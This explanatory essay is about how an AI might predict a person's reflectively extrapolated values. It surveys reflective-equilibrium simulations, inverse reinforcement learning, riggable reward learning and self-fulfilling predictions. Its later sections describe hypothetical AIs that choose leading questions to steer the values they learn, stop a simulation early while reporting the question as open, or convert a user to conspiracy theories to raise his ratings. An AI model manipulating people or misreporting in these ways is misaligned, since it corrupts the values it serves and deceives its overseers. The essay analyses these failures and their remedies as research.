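Real people don't start with every argument in view. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated agents who take up cases one by one. Each agent has a rule consisting of a paradigm case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the paradigm and still fall under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can change the paradigm, change the tolerance, set the intuition aside or postpone the case. The agent never reconsiders a case it has classified.

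A small example in the style of this model shows how order can matter. Marta's paradigm of wrongdoing is kicking a dog for fun. She compares cases on four features: whether the animal suffers, whether the act is avoidable, whether someone does it for enjoyment, and whether the victim is a farm animal. Anything that differs from the paradigm in at most one feature counts as wrong. She will consider two cases:

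- A painful and avoidable laboratory test on a dog, which differs from the paradigm only because nobody does it for enjoyment. She has no intuition about it.
- The painless killing of a pig for bacon, which differs in two features. She has an intuition that it is wrong.

If the laboratory test comes first, her rule classifies it as wrong. She then wants to change her paradigm to cover the pig, but the two cases differ in three features, so no paradigm is within one feature of both. She can't reopen the laboratory case, so she sets her intuition aside and permits killing the pig. If the pig comes first, she changes one feature of her paradigm and condemns the killing. The laboratory test is now two features away from the new paradigm, so she permits it. Kicking dogs is wrong in both orders, but the other two verdicts switch.

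Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten agents on cases with five features and counted how many different equilibria each group reached. When the agents had little in common, they reached close to ten on average. Groups that started from different rules agreed less, even at their best, than groups that started from the same rule did at their worst. More intuitions led to more disagreement, because every conflict between an intuition and the rule gave the agents another chance to respond differently.

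Many agents converged when they had the same starting rule, way of handling conflicts, ranking of the features, number of intuitions and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share so much. Even when agents saw the cases in the same order, a little randomness in how they responded to conflicts made their final rules diverge, and different orders made them diverge further. Sharing a starting rule increased the overlap between final rules more than sharing an order of cases did, but most runs ended with little overlap even when agents shared both. In this model, a predictor that committed itself to a fair order of cases would still strongly influence the conclusion through how it resolved each conflict.

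Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that they chose their simplifications to favor success, so real people should find convergence harder. That is doubtful for one simplification, the rule against reconsidering cases. The rule guarantees that each agent finishes, but it also makes every early decision permanent. Agents who could go back might correct some of their differences. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge a trade-off, since agents with more freedom might never reach an equilibrium. Their results therefore apply best to a predictor that simulates a person's reflection in a single pass.

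### What mathematics proves about order

Dialectical systems can revise earlier decisions. The logician Roberto Magari introduced them in the 1970s to describe how mathematicians find axioms by trial and error. A system accepts claims from a list one by one while working out their consequences. When it finds a contradiction, it identifies the shortest opening stretch of the list that produces it, deletes the last claim in that stretch, and reconsiders all the later claims.

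Consider three claims: the pigs behind Marta's bacon suffer seriously, it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a minor pleasure, and there is nothing wrong with her eating that bacon. If bacon is a minor pleasure and buying it causes the suffering, any two of these claims are consistent, but the three together are not. The system deletes whichever comes last. Depending on the order of the list, Marta becomes a vegetarian, gives up her principle about suffering, or denies that the pigs suffer.

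The order of proposals can therefore determine the final theory, even when the system is free to go back. Suppose a set of claims from a finite list is consistent, but adding any other claim on the list would make it inconsistent. Putting the claims in that set first makes them the final theory. The order makes no difference only if there is just one such set, as when all the claims on the list are consistent with each other. *Comparing Dialectical Systems* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) treats the list as an entrenchment ordering, which ranks claims by how readily the system gives them up.

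Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Trial and Error Mathematics*, studied systems that replace a troublesome claim with a revised one instead of deleting it. They proved that the final beliefs do not depend on how quickly, or in what order, the consequences of the claims come to light. If Marta reasoned like this, she would end up with the same beliefs whether she noticed a contradiction in her first year or her tenth, because she would undo whatever she had built on the claim that caused it.

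This means that an AI predictor needs to justify how it ranks the claims, but not the timing of Marta's discoveries. It could base the ranking on how firmly she holds each conviction, which is a fact about her, rather than on the order in which it happens to present the claims. But she has no settled ranking for arguments she has never heard, so the AI would have to supply one.

The way a system repairs its beliefs also affects which beliefs it can end up with. It might delete the claim that all prime numbers are odd, or replace it with the claim that all primes greater than 2 are odd. Andrews and San Mauro prove that systems able to do both can reach some final sets of beliefs that systems limited to replacement cannot. They also point out that any contradiction in a system's beliefs eventually shows up, but no amount of checking can in general rule one out. An AI that stops simulating Marta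 after a century may have missed a contradiction that would have appeared a year later.

### Coherence without an answer key

A recent result appears to give coherence a stronger role. If making beliefs more coherent also made them more accurate, a predictor could judge the possible endpoints of Marta's reflection by their coherence alone. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim of this kind about language models. It sets out to explain why some methods, such as debate between models, improve a model's accuracy without outside feedback, sometimes as much as training on correct answers would.

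They measure the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the language model assigns to the whole set, considering each answer given the others. To increase coherence, their algorithm repeatedly picks a question and has the model answer it again given all its current answers to the other questions. They describe reflective equilibrium as a possible end state of this procedure.

The central theorem is about learning from a few correct answers and many unanswered questions. A model may fit the known answers but do badly on the rest. A standard remedy is to penalize sets of answers that are improbable under a prior, a probability distribution chosen in advance. Qiu and colleagues prove that the prior with the best worst-case guarantee is the one closest to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available in practice.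 They also offer a conjecture about when the same benefit appears if no correct answers are given.

The method can therefore run without an answer key, but its guarantee still depends on correct answers existing. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that the model's answer matches one from the process that generates the true answers, and they say that the supervision is already embedded in the pretrained model. This makes sense for arithmetic or geography, because the training text contains many correct answers.

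It is much less clear what the true answers to Marta's question would be. If they are the opinions people usually express in writing, coherence might help a model predict common opinion, but she didn't ask for that. If they are the conclusions she would reach after ideal reflection, no model has trained on a sample of them, and nobody can check how close a model's prior comes to them. A model could then become more coherent while moving further from her conclusion. The coherence measure also has no counterpart to faithfulness. Unless the AI builds Marta's own judgments into the calculation, the language model alone determines which beliefs fit together.

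The theory also assumes there are no order effects, meaning that the combined probability of several answers is the same in whatever order the model takes them. This is true of ideal Bayesian reasoning, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is only approximately true of a language model reading examples in its prompt. They don't expect the error to be severe when the examples are well mixed. In experiments they describe as preliminary, they report that coherence was a better indicator of truthfulness than asking a language model to judge the answers. This supports using coherence to find mistakes on questions that have answers, but it gives no reason to think that a person would reach the more coherent of two moral views.

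### From toy agents to people

The percentages in these studies describe randomly generated arguments and agents, so Freivogel's 77 percent is not the probability that Marta has a single equilibrium. Human moral views are far from random, since almost everyone starts out thinking that cruelty is wrong. Baumgaertner and Lassiter gave their agents intuitions that clustered around a shared feature. This helped the agents agree only when they had intuitions about no more than roughly a tenth of the cases. However, real intuitions may be organized in ways that the model can't represent.

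Toy agents are better for testing general claims. For example, the simulations provide counterexamples to the claim that any two people who start from the same judgments and apply the method correctly must agree in the end. A defender of that claim has to explain which of the models' rules is wrong and what should replace it. The explanation may well succeed, because both models leave out important parts of reflection. The agents in Beisbart and colleagues' model, for instance, never come up with new arguments.

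Neither model lets agents talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared their rules and verdicts would agree much faster. If they are right, the simulations exaggerate how far real communities would diverge. That would help a predictor little with one person, because the predictor would still have to decide whom the simulated Marta talks to.

Researchers might eventually measure the weights. Beisbart and colleagues mention that an observer could choose weights to match how a person changes her mind. A single observation wouldn't be enough to determine them, however. In the trolley example, the best-scoring state preserves the person's view that the bystander may divert the trolley if faithfulness has more weight than account, or more than four times the weight of systematicity. Seeing her keep that view would rule out some weightings, but many would remain,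 and these could give different results in the next case.

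## Why behavior alone does not fix a person's values

Watching how Marta changes her mind would narrow down the weights in a model of her reflection. But even an AI that could predict what she would do in every situation could still be wrong about what she values, because the same behavior can come from one set of values pursued well or from another set pursued badly. Extrapolating her reflection is meant to keep her values and remove her mistakes, so the AI has to distinguish the two.

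### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. It represents those wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. To infer rewards from actions, a researcher has to assume something about how well the agent pursues those rewards. Researchers usually assume that people mostly choose the best action and make random errors, but many human errors are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an AI could infer if it didn't know in advance how rational the person was.

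They divide a person into a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including all of the person's biases. Her complete pattern of behavior is her policy π, and a planner and a reward are compatible with it if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so further observation can't help. Finding the planner p and the reward function R is then a little like trying to name two numbers when told only that they add up to 10.

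Every possible reward is compatible with what Marta does. If she pays for her nephew's driving lessons, she may want him to do well and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead want him to fail but always do whatever most frustrates her own wishes, or she may want nothing and pay out of habit. This follows because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces her actual behavior is compatible with any reward. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an AI does on her behalf, it can't rule out a reward under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

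### Why simplicity does not pick the sensible split

Scientists often face a similar problem. Infinitely many curves pass through the same data points, and scientists prefer a simple one. The perverse theory of Marta might just be needlessly complicated.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then construct three pairs that produce π but give no useful information about the person.

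| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π regardless of the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She always does the thing she most dislikes |

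The argument that these pairs are simple runs as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair compatible with π, whatever it turns out to be.
2. Running its planner on its reward produces π. One short extra instruction therefore turns a program for the pair into a program for π.
3. A few more short instructions turn π into any of the pairs in the table.
4. So each pair in the table is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair there is.

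A sensible pair (p, R) also has a counterpart, (−p, −R). The counterpart reverses the sign of every reward, and its planner reverses the signs back before using them, so the behavior stays the same. Making this change again takes only a short instruction, so a model in which Marta wants her nephew to fail is about as simple as one in which she loves him. An AI that adopted the first model and corrected her supposed errors would help her ruin him.

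The length of an instruction depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express these basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the pairs in the table. A sensible pair has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. And thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple recipe for separating biases from wants.

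One objection is that the same reasoning would count against physics. A theory with no real laws could list everything that ever happens as the initial state of the universe, and the true laws are also complicated and hard to find. Yet most people think a preference for simplicity helps physicists. The sensible account of Marta might likewise be the shortest description of her behavior. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it does little to solve the problem of the mirror image. Even if the loving Marta had the shortest program, the perverse Marta's would be only a few symbols longer, and a different programming language could reverse a gap that small.

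An AI that knew π could still predict what Marta would say after any fully specified course of reflection. But it couldn't learn from π which conditions for reflection would be better for her, because that depends on which of her tendencies are faults.

### Error or value: partiality to family

The perverse Marta is clearly absurd, but ordinary partiality to family is harder to classify. Suppose Marta helps her nephew instead of a stranger unless the stranger would gain at least 20 times as much. If the nephew would gain *a* and the stranger *b*, she helps the nephew whenever 20*a* is greater than *b*.

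On one reading, she values her nephew's good 20 times as much as a stranger's and acts on this flawlessly. On the other, she values them equally, but strangers are far away and hard to picture, so her planner divides their gains by 20 before comparing them. On both readings she helps her nephew whenever *a* is greater than *b*/20, so no choice she could make between the two would show which reading is correct.

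When the AI removes Marta's errors, the two readings lead to different conclusions. Under the first, she keeps paying for the driving lessons, while under the second she gives the money to whichever stranger needs it most.

Other evidence about her also fits both readings. She once wrote to a friend that every child matters equally, which could express her real values or just be the kind of thing people say. If photographs of children abroad made her give more to them, the photographs might have corrected a blind spot or manipulated her. If she became impartial after a year of moral philosophy, she might have seen through a bias, or clever people might have argued her out of a kind of love. Armstrong and Mindermann mention reflective equilibrium among the proposals for finding a person's real reward, and call all of them underdefined and disputed. In the simulations of reflective equilibrium,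 much depends on the weight someone chooses to put on faithfulness.

Even textbook biases can look like values. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) argues that the anchoring bias, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it, is formally very close to a preference about taste. In both cases, some feature of the situation changes how much a person will pay. People consider only the anchoring bias a mistake, but the payments alone don't show that difference.

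Looking inside the brain might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. Either she wants money and thinks she has the better hand, or she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win and thinks she has the worse one. If her decision procedure calculated the odds from the cards and called when they favored her, she would seem to want the money. If it judged Bob's hand from his confident manner and called when he was likely to win, she would seem to want Bob. But this works only if the parts of the procedure represent what their names suggest, and neurons aren't labeled. In a follow-up post with the same main title, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues that even someone who knew the whole mechanism could label its parts as beliefs and preferences in several ways. So even if a scan revealed the circuit that divides strangers'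 gains by 20, it would not settle which reading of Marta is right.

### How much researchers can recover with assumptions

In practice, researchers assume a planner and infer what they can. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyzes how this inference can still go wrong.

Several rewards usually fit the behavior even when the assumed planner is exactly right, a problem called partial identifiability. If Marta drives to her mother's house every Sunday, the reward could be for the visit or for the drive, and her Sundays would look the same. For one standard model, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behavior determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential", roughly a bonus the person gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. The ambiguity is harmless until circumstances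 change. If the road closed halfway, Marta would still set off only if she liked the drive, and a century of reflection would be a much larger change than a closed road.

The assumed planner may also be wrong, a problem called misspecification. Most models, for instance, assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists find that people are especially impatient about immediate rewards. Skalse and Abate think that nobody will fully eliminate either problem, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They derive exact conditions under which a standard model is robust to being wrong about the person. They also cite experiments in which assuming the wrong planner led to large errors about the reward, and the errors shrank as the planner became more realistic. So better psychology helps, and the Occam result doesn't make every model of Marta equally bad.

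Behavior alone does not reveal a person's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Marta might give little to strangers because she thinks charities waste the money or because she doesn't much care about strangers, and better information could change her giving only in the first case.

Extrapolation concerns someone who is still learning, and what a predictor can infer from her choices depends heavily on how it assumes she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of learner. The first is guaranteed only to do nearly as well, on average, as the best option in hindsight. An observer can identify her best option well enough by copying her latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to find out how much she values the others. The second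 chooses the options she estimates to be better more often, according to a fixed formula, and her estimates improve as she learns. How often she chooses each option reveals how strongly she prefers it. A predictor could treat Marta's occasional gifts to strangers as a measure of how much she cares about strangers if it assumed she was the second kind of learner, but not if it assumed she was the first.

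Some researchers try to estimate biases directly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 simulated drivers with different mixtures of three biases. Biases with potentially serious consequences, such as ignoring parked cars, were harder to identify.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that observation alone cannot identify some biases. Suppose half of a diner's meals at a restaurant are good, and she experiences half of the bad ones as good. She is then satisfied 75 percent of the time. If the same bias affects her everywhere, she chooses restaurants exactly as an unbiased diner would in a town where meals were good that much more often. An observer who sees only the choices has to guess which diner she is.

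An experiment can sometimes distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one. To test for confirmation bias, which leads people to discount bad results that contradict their expectations, Biechy and colleagues have the AI make a favored option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person abandons the option, while a strongly biased one sticks with it. The test can miss other biases. For example, someone who only overlooks some good results still recognizes every forced failure, just as an unbiased person does.

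The experiment also assumes an answer to the question about values. If Marta kept paying after her nephew had failed his driving test nine times, she would appear to have confirmation bias. But she might know that he drives badly and keep paying out of loyalty.

### Where the missing assumptions come from

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely. An AI could use them too, and a few labeled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", might be enough to start.

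Some readers deny that the AI needs such assumptions. One told Armstrong that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is factually wrong. He compared preferences to temperature, saying that people can number a thermometer in either direction, but some things are still hotter than others. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong holds that attributing preferences is an interpretation, which feels like observation because humans share the same machinery for empathy. The reader has a strong case about agony, but it is much less clear that any such fact settles whether Marta's factor of 20 is a value, since she doesn't feel it as a liking for one thing over another.

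Armstrong thought in 2020 that labeled examples might work very well or rather badly. In his optimistic scenario, they teach the AI roughly what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest from novels and psychology papers. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for examples to separate, and the AI treats a psychology paper only as more human behavior to predict. Today's language models are evidence for the optimistic scenario in ordinary cases. They can usually explain why anchoring is a bias and a taste for chocolate isn't, and they recognize without being told that Marta does not secretly want her nephew to fail.

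In contested cases, however, the people who supply the labels disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. Marta's own opinion may be no steadier, because people's assessments of their own values, they note, shift with details as trivial as question order. The AI must also interpret her answer. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong mentions an open choice between starting from a person's everyday values and starting from her wishes about what her values should be. If Marta wishes she were fairer, an AI that started from that wish might make her impartial between her nephew and a stranger. An AI that started from her attachments might take "fairer" to mean treating all her nephews alike.

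Training on human text also leaves room for the predictor's own assumptions. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and are meant to represent human preferences. Developers build them on top of existing language models. When the researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. The same developer had used the same preference data to build a reward model on Meta's Llama, and that one scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, and those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data and found the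 difference surprisingly durable.

One-word answers are not much like a judgment about Marta's nephew, and the differences were moderate. Still, the preference data, the part that came from people's judgments, did not remove the differences the models started with.

Human judgments therefore help the predictor most where people agree. In those cases a familiar assumption is the right one to use, because "error" here means what people would call an error. Where people disagree, familiarity mainly makes an assumption harder to notice, since a reader who shares it will take it for a fact about Marta. Human writers have long both defended and attacked partiality to family, so the text alone can't settle her case. Something as remote from her as a developer's choice of base model may settle it instead.

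## When an AI gains by steering the values it learns

A developer's choice of base model can unintentionally tilt a prediction about Marta. A tilt is more worrying if the AI gains from it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how an AI can gain from steering the values it learns, even if it starts with no preference between the possible answers. This can happen when the AI is still learning its values but already earns reward for satisfying whatever it learns.

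### Learning a goal while pursuing it

In their model, a history *h* is the complete record of an agent's actions and observations. A learning process ρ is any rule that turns a history into probabilities for the candidate reward functions *R*, written P(R | h, ρ). The definition is deliberately broad, so it covers an agent that asks a person what she wants and also one that writes an answer on the ground and then reads it.

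Their main example is a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who will adopt whatever the first parent she asks recommends. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. What she accomplishes by asking depends on what she believes about her parents:

- If she knows that they agree, but not on which career, either parent's answer tells her something about the world.
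- If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she chooses her career by choosing whom to ask.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, regardless of what the other would say, she can't improve her odds of hearing "banker". But whenever they would disagree, her career still depends on whom she asks.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if nothing the agent does can shift, on average, what it will learn. In symbols, the sum

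$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\; e_\rho(h), \qquad \text{where } e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R,$$

has to be the same for every policy π, which here means the agent's way of choosing actions. The history so far is $h_m$, and ξ stands for the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. The term $e_\rho(h)$ is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history *h*. If the sum depends on π, the process is riggable, as it is for the child who knows that her parents disagree.

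A process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can only reveal facts about the values and never change them:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

Here μ is a possible world, and η is a rule that assigns each world its correct values, whatever the agent does. The history helps the agent work out which world it is in, and η then gives the values for that world. Only the child whose parents agree has an uninfluenceable process.

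Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an AI can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it earns the point if its side loses. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

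Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same averages. The counterpart can be strange, because only the averages have to match. In one counterpart for the child whose parents answer independently, when both parents would say "banker", the correct reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

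An AI that knows Marta's reflection is path-dependent is like the child whose parents disagree. If starting with the slaughterhouse footage would make her a vegetarian and starting with her kindly neighbors would not, then by simulating only one of these orders, the AI learns nothing new about her and just chooses which values it will serve.

### Choosing a question for its answer

Suppose an AI plans Marta's meals and earns points for how well they satisfy the values it has learned. If it learns values A, that she is content to eat meat, it can earn 10 points. If it learns values B, that she objects to harming animals, it can earn only 1, because the meals are harder to plan. It may ask her one question first. Question 1, whether she would miss her mother's Sunday roast, leads it to learn A with probability 0.9. Question 2, whether she could kill the pig herself, leads it to learn A with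 probability 0.1. The expected yields are

$$\text{Question 1: } 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 9.1$$

$$\text{Question 2: } 0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$$

so the AI asks about the roast. A conscientious interviewer might ask either question, and the AI has nothing against vegetarians. Its incentive comes from the way it learns, quite apart from any preferences that training may have given it.

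A more careful AI would discount the answer to a leading question. Suppose it starts out thinking values A and B are equally likely, and knows that 99 percent of people with values A would say they'd miss the roast, but so would 81 percent of people with values B. A yes then raises the probability of A only from 0.5 to 0.55, while a no lowers it to 0.05. Since 90 percent of people would say yes, the average probability of A after the answer is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, the same as before the question. The AI now expects 5.5 points whichever question it asks. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion post to the paper, calls this the conservation of expected evidence, which means that a learner can't know in advance which way the evidence will move its beliefs on average.

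This correction works only if Marta has values A or values B before anyone asks. If the question is what she would think after a century of reflection, and that reflection could lead her to either set of values, there is no earlier fact that her answer could be evidence of.

Designers could also rescale the points so that A and B both yield 10. The AI would then be indifferent between the questions. But the process would still be riggable, and the incentive to rig it would return as soon as one set of values became easier to satisfy than the other.

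A riggable process can make an AI accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the AI now loses 5 points for asking question 1, whatever it learns. It would score 5 instead of 10 under values A, and −4 instead of 1 under values B, so asking about the roast is worse by either standard. The AI still asks, because its expected score is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−4) = 4.1, which is more than 1.9. In the paper's version, the child loses 1 point under either career by asking the mother, but still asks her because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

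Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a loss that is certain under every candidate reward function. If the process is riggable, the candidate reward functions can always be reassigned so that the best policy accepts such a loss. Whether a particular riggable process is harmful therefore depends on its candidate reward functions.

They also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is nearer than the mother, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. A second agent, which they call counterfactual, aims at whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her. They treat her answer as correct.

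| What the agent believes | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent goes to the mother for an answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids both parents, because hearing "doctor" would commit it to the reward function that yields less. It takes the money while remaining formally undecided. An AI predicting Marta's reflection could do something similar by ending the simulation a month before it expected her to give up meat and reporting that the question was still open.

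Cautious rules can make this worse. In an example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If a cautious rule requires it to identify the honest guard with certainty before accepting his answer, it can stop investigating just short of certainty, or force the honest guard to say "death" in the meantime.

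Armstrong and colleagues designed the grid to display these failures, so the results show that the failures are possible but not how common they would be in practice.

### Asking what would have happened without the AI

The counterfactual agent illustrates a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An AI told to maximize the reward written on a note that will be in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to the note that would have been there had nobody turned the AI on, the AI can still write a note, but that note has no bearing on what it is supposed to maximize.

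To apply this to any learning process, designers choose a default policy π. For each possible world, the correct values are the ones the original process would have learned if the agent had followed the default:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The result is always uninfluenceable. Suppose the default for Marta were a fixed interview. The AI would have to serve the values that interview would have revealed, whatever it actually asked her, so it would no longer gain by bringing up the roast.

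But the default now has the influence that the AI's choices had before. On the grid, the mother's answer counts as correct only because the default policy is to walk to her. If the default were to walk to the father, his answer would count as correct instead. Fixing a default order for Marta's arguments would stop the AI from choosing an order because of the conclusion it leads to, which is a gain if the people who fix the order have no stake in what she eats. But it would not show that the resulting conclusion is more Marta's own than the one she would reach under another order.

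Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy requires designers to work out a great deal rigorously in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the AI can apply. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable, since the AI can influence what they change.

This conflicts with other safeguards. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to call a programmer when an extrapolation became too muddled, and Leike wanted to record new deliberations as people changed their minds. Both arrangements let people correct the AI, but they also give it a chance to influence those people. A process that nobody can change after launch avoids this problem, but it also keeps every mistake its designers made. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify, but they don't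 offer one.

### Predictions that make themselves true

The AI that plans Marta's meals gains from learning A because it will act on what it learns. A system that only predicts her conclusion, and is rewarded for accuracy, has no such reason to favor A. This suggests using separate systems to predict her conclusion and to plan her meals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design of this kind. The predictor learns to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed set of data. The effects of using a prediction never feed back into that training, and developers may not choose between versions of the predictor by their effects on the world. Any action comes from separate code that people can inspect. The predictor can still forecast what its own answers would cause, but training never rewards it for causing one outcome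 rather than another.

Even with the jobs separated, predictions still have effects because people act on them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors will also see the answer. A confident forecast brings in money and effort, which make success more likely, while a bleak one drives them away. In his example, the probability of success would be 0.1 if the AI announced 0.1, 0.8 if it announced 0.8, and 0.9 if it announced 0.9. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a prediction a fixed point if it equals what the predictor believes, given that it has made that prediction. All three answers are honest and accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the AI should give.

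The same could happen to Marta. If an AI tells her that she would come to reject meat, she might read the books it mentions, start cooking lentils, and reject meat within a year. If it tells her that she would go on eating pork, she might never open the books. Either prediction could come true, so her later agreement would be weak evidence of what she would have concluded without it. Comparing a prediction with a person's later conclusion is therefore a weaker test if she has seen the prediction.

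A predictor rewarded for accuracy might also learn to prefer some fixed points to others. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), ordinary accuracy scores give a predictor an incentive to make an outcome more extreme when it can affect that outcome. A predictor might learn to do this even if nobody trained it to influence anything. It could learn from historical data and generalize badly once its predictions started to affect outcomes, or competition could favor systems whose predictions came true. As a remedy, the paper proposes having predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

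*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for whether a model steers the outcomes it predicts. Researchers ask the model which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, once after telling it that they will try to do whatever it predicts and once after telling it that they will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simple experiments only in the first case, it would seem to be choosing a future that is easy to predict.

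Bengio and colleagues would have the inspectable code choose between several fixed points, under written criteria. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking one answer. He would instead have the AI report a set of probabilities, calculated by a fixed mathematical rule. This would be the smallest set that contains exactly the outcomes that could follow if people adopted any part of it.

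Even this leaves a modeling choice. In a worked version of the startup example, success has a probability of 0.4 if the AI gives no answer, and the smallest set then includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. An alternative rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules a real modeling decision, but somebody can make it in advance so that the AI doesn't make it.

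Heitzig also criticizes asking an AI what would happen if nobody read its answer. The founder will read it, so the answer describes a world she isn't in. This is a good objection when someone wants a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the counterfactual remedy for learning values, because people may want to know what Marta would have concluded without the AI's interference.

Even if Bengio and colleagues' predictor works as intended, it would leave much of Marta's problem unsolved. Their safety theorem depends on assumptions about training that they argue for but have not tested, and it covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. An AI could slant Marta's reflection with one defensible choice of order, which might not count as an error. They also record contested moral claims as facts about who said what, and do not guarantee that the predictor would converge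 on moral truth. Their design removes a motive for steering, but someone still has to specify which reflection the AI should predict.

### When the AI changes the person

An AI can have a fixed goal and still gain by manipulating someone. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an AI that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. It has nothing left to learn, so its learning process counts as uninfluenceable, but it would do very well by giving the teacher a drug that made her smile.

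*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies AIs that can change what people want. In its model, a person's reward function depends on her state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In one example, an AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even if it is always right about what he currently wants.

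Making the AI more short-sighted would protect Bob, but it can cause other harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases people immediately but makes them lose trust later. An AI that looks only one step ahead shows them clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

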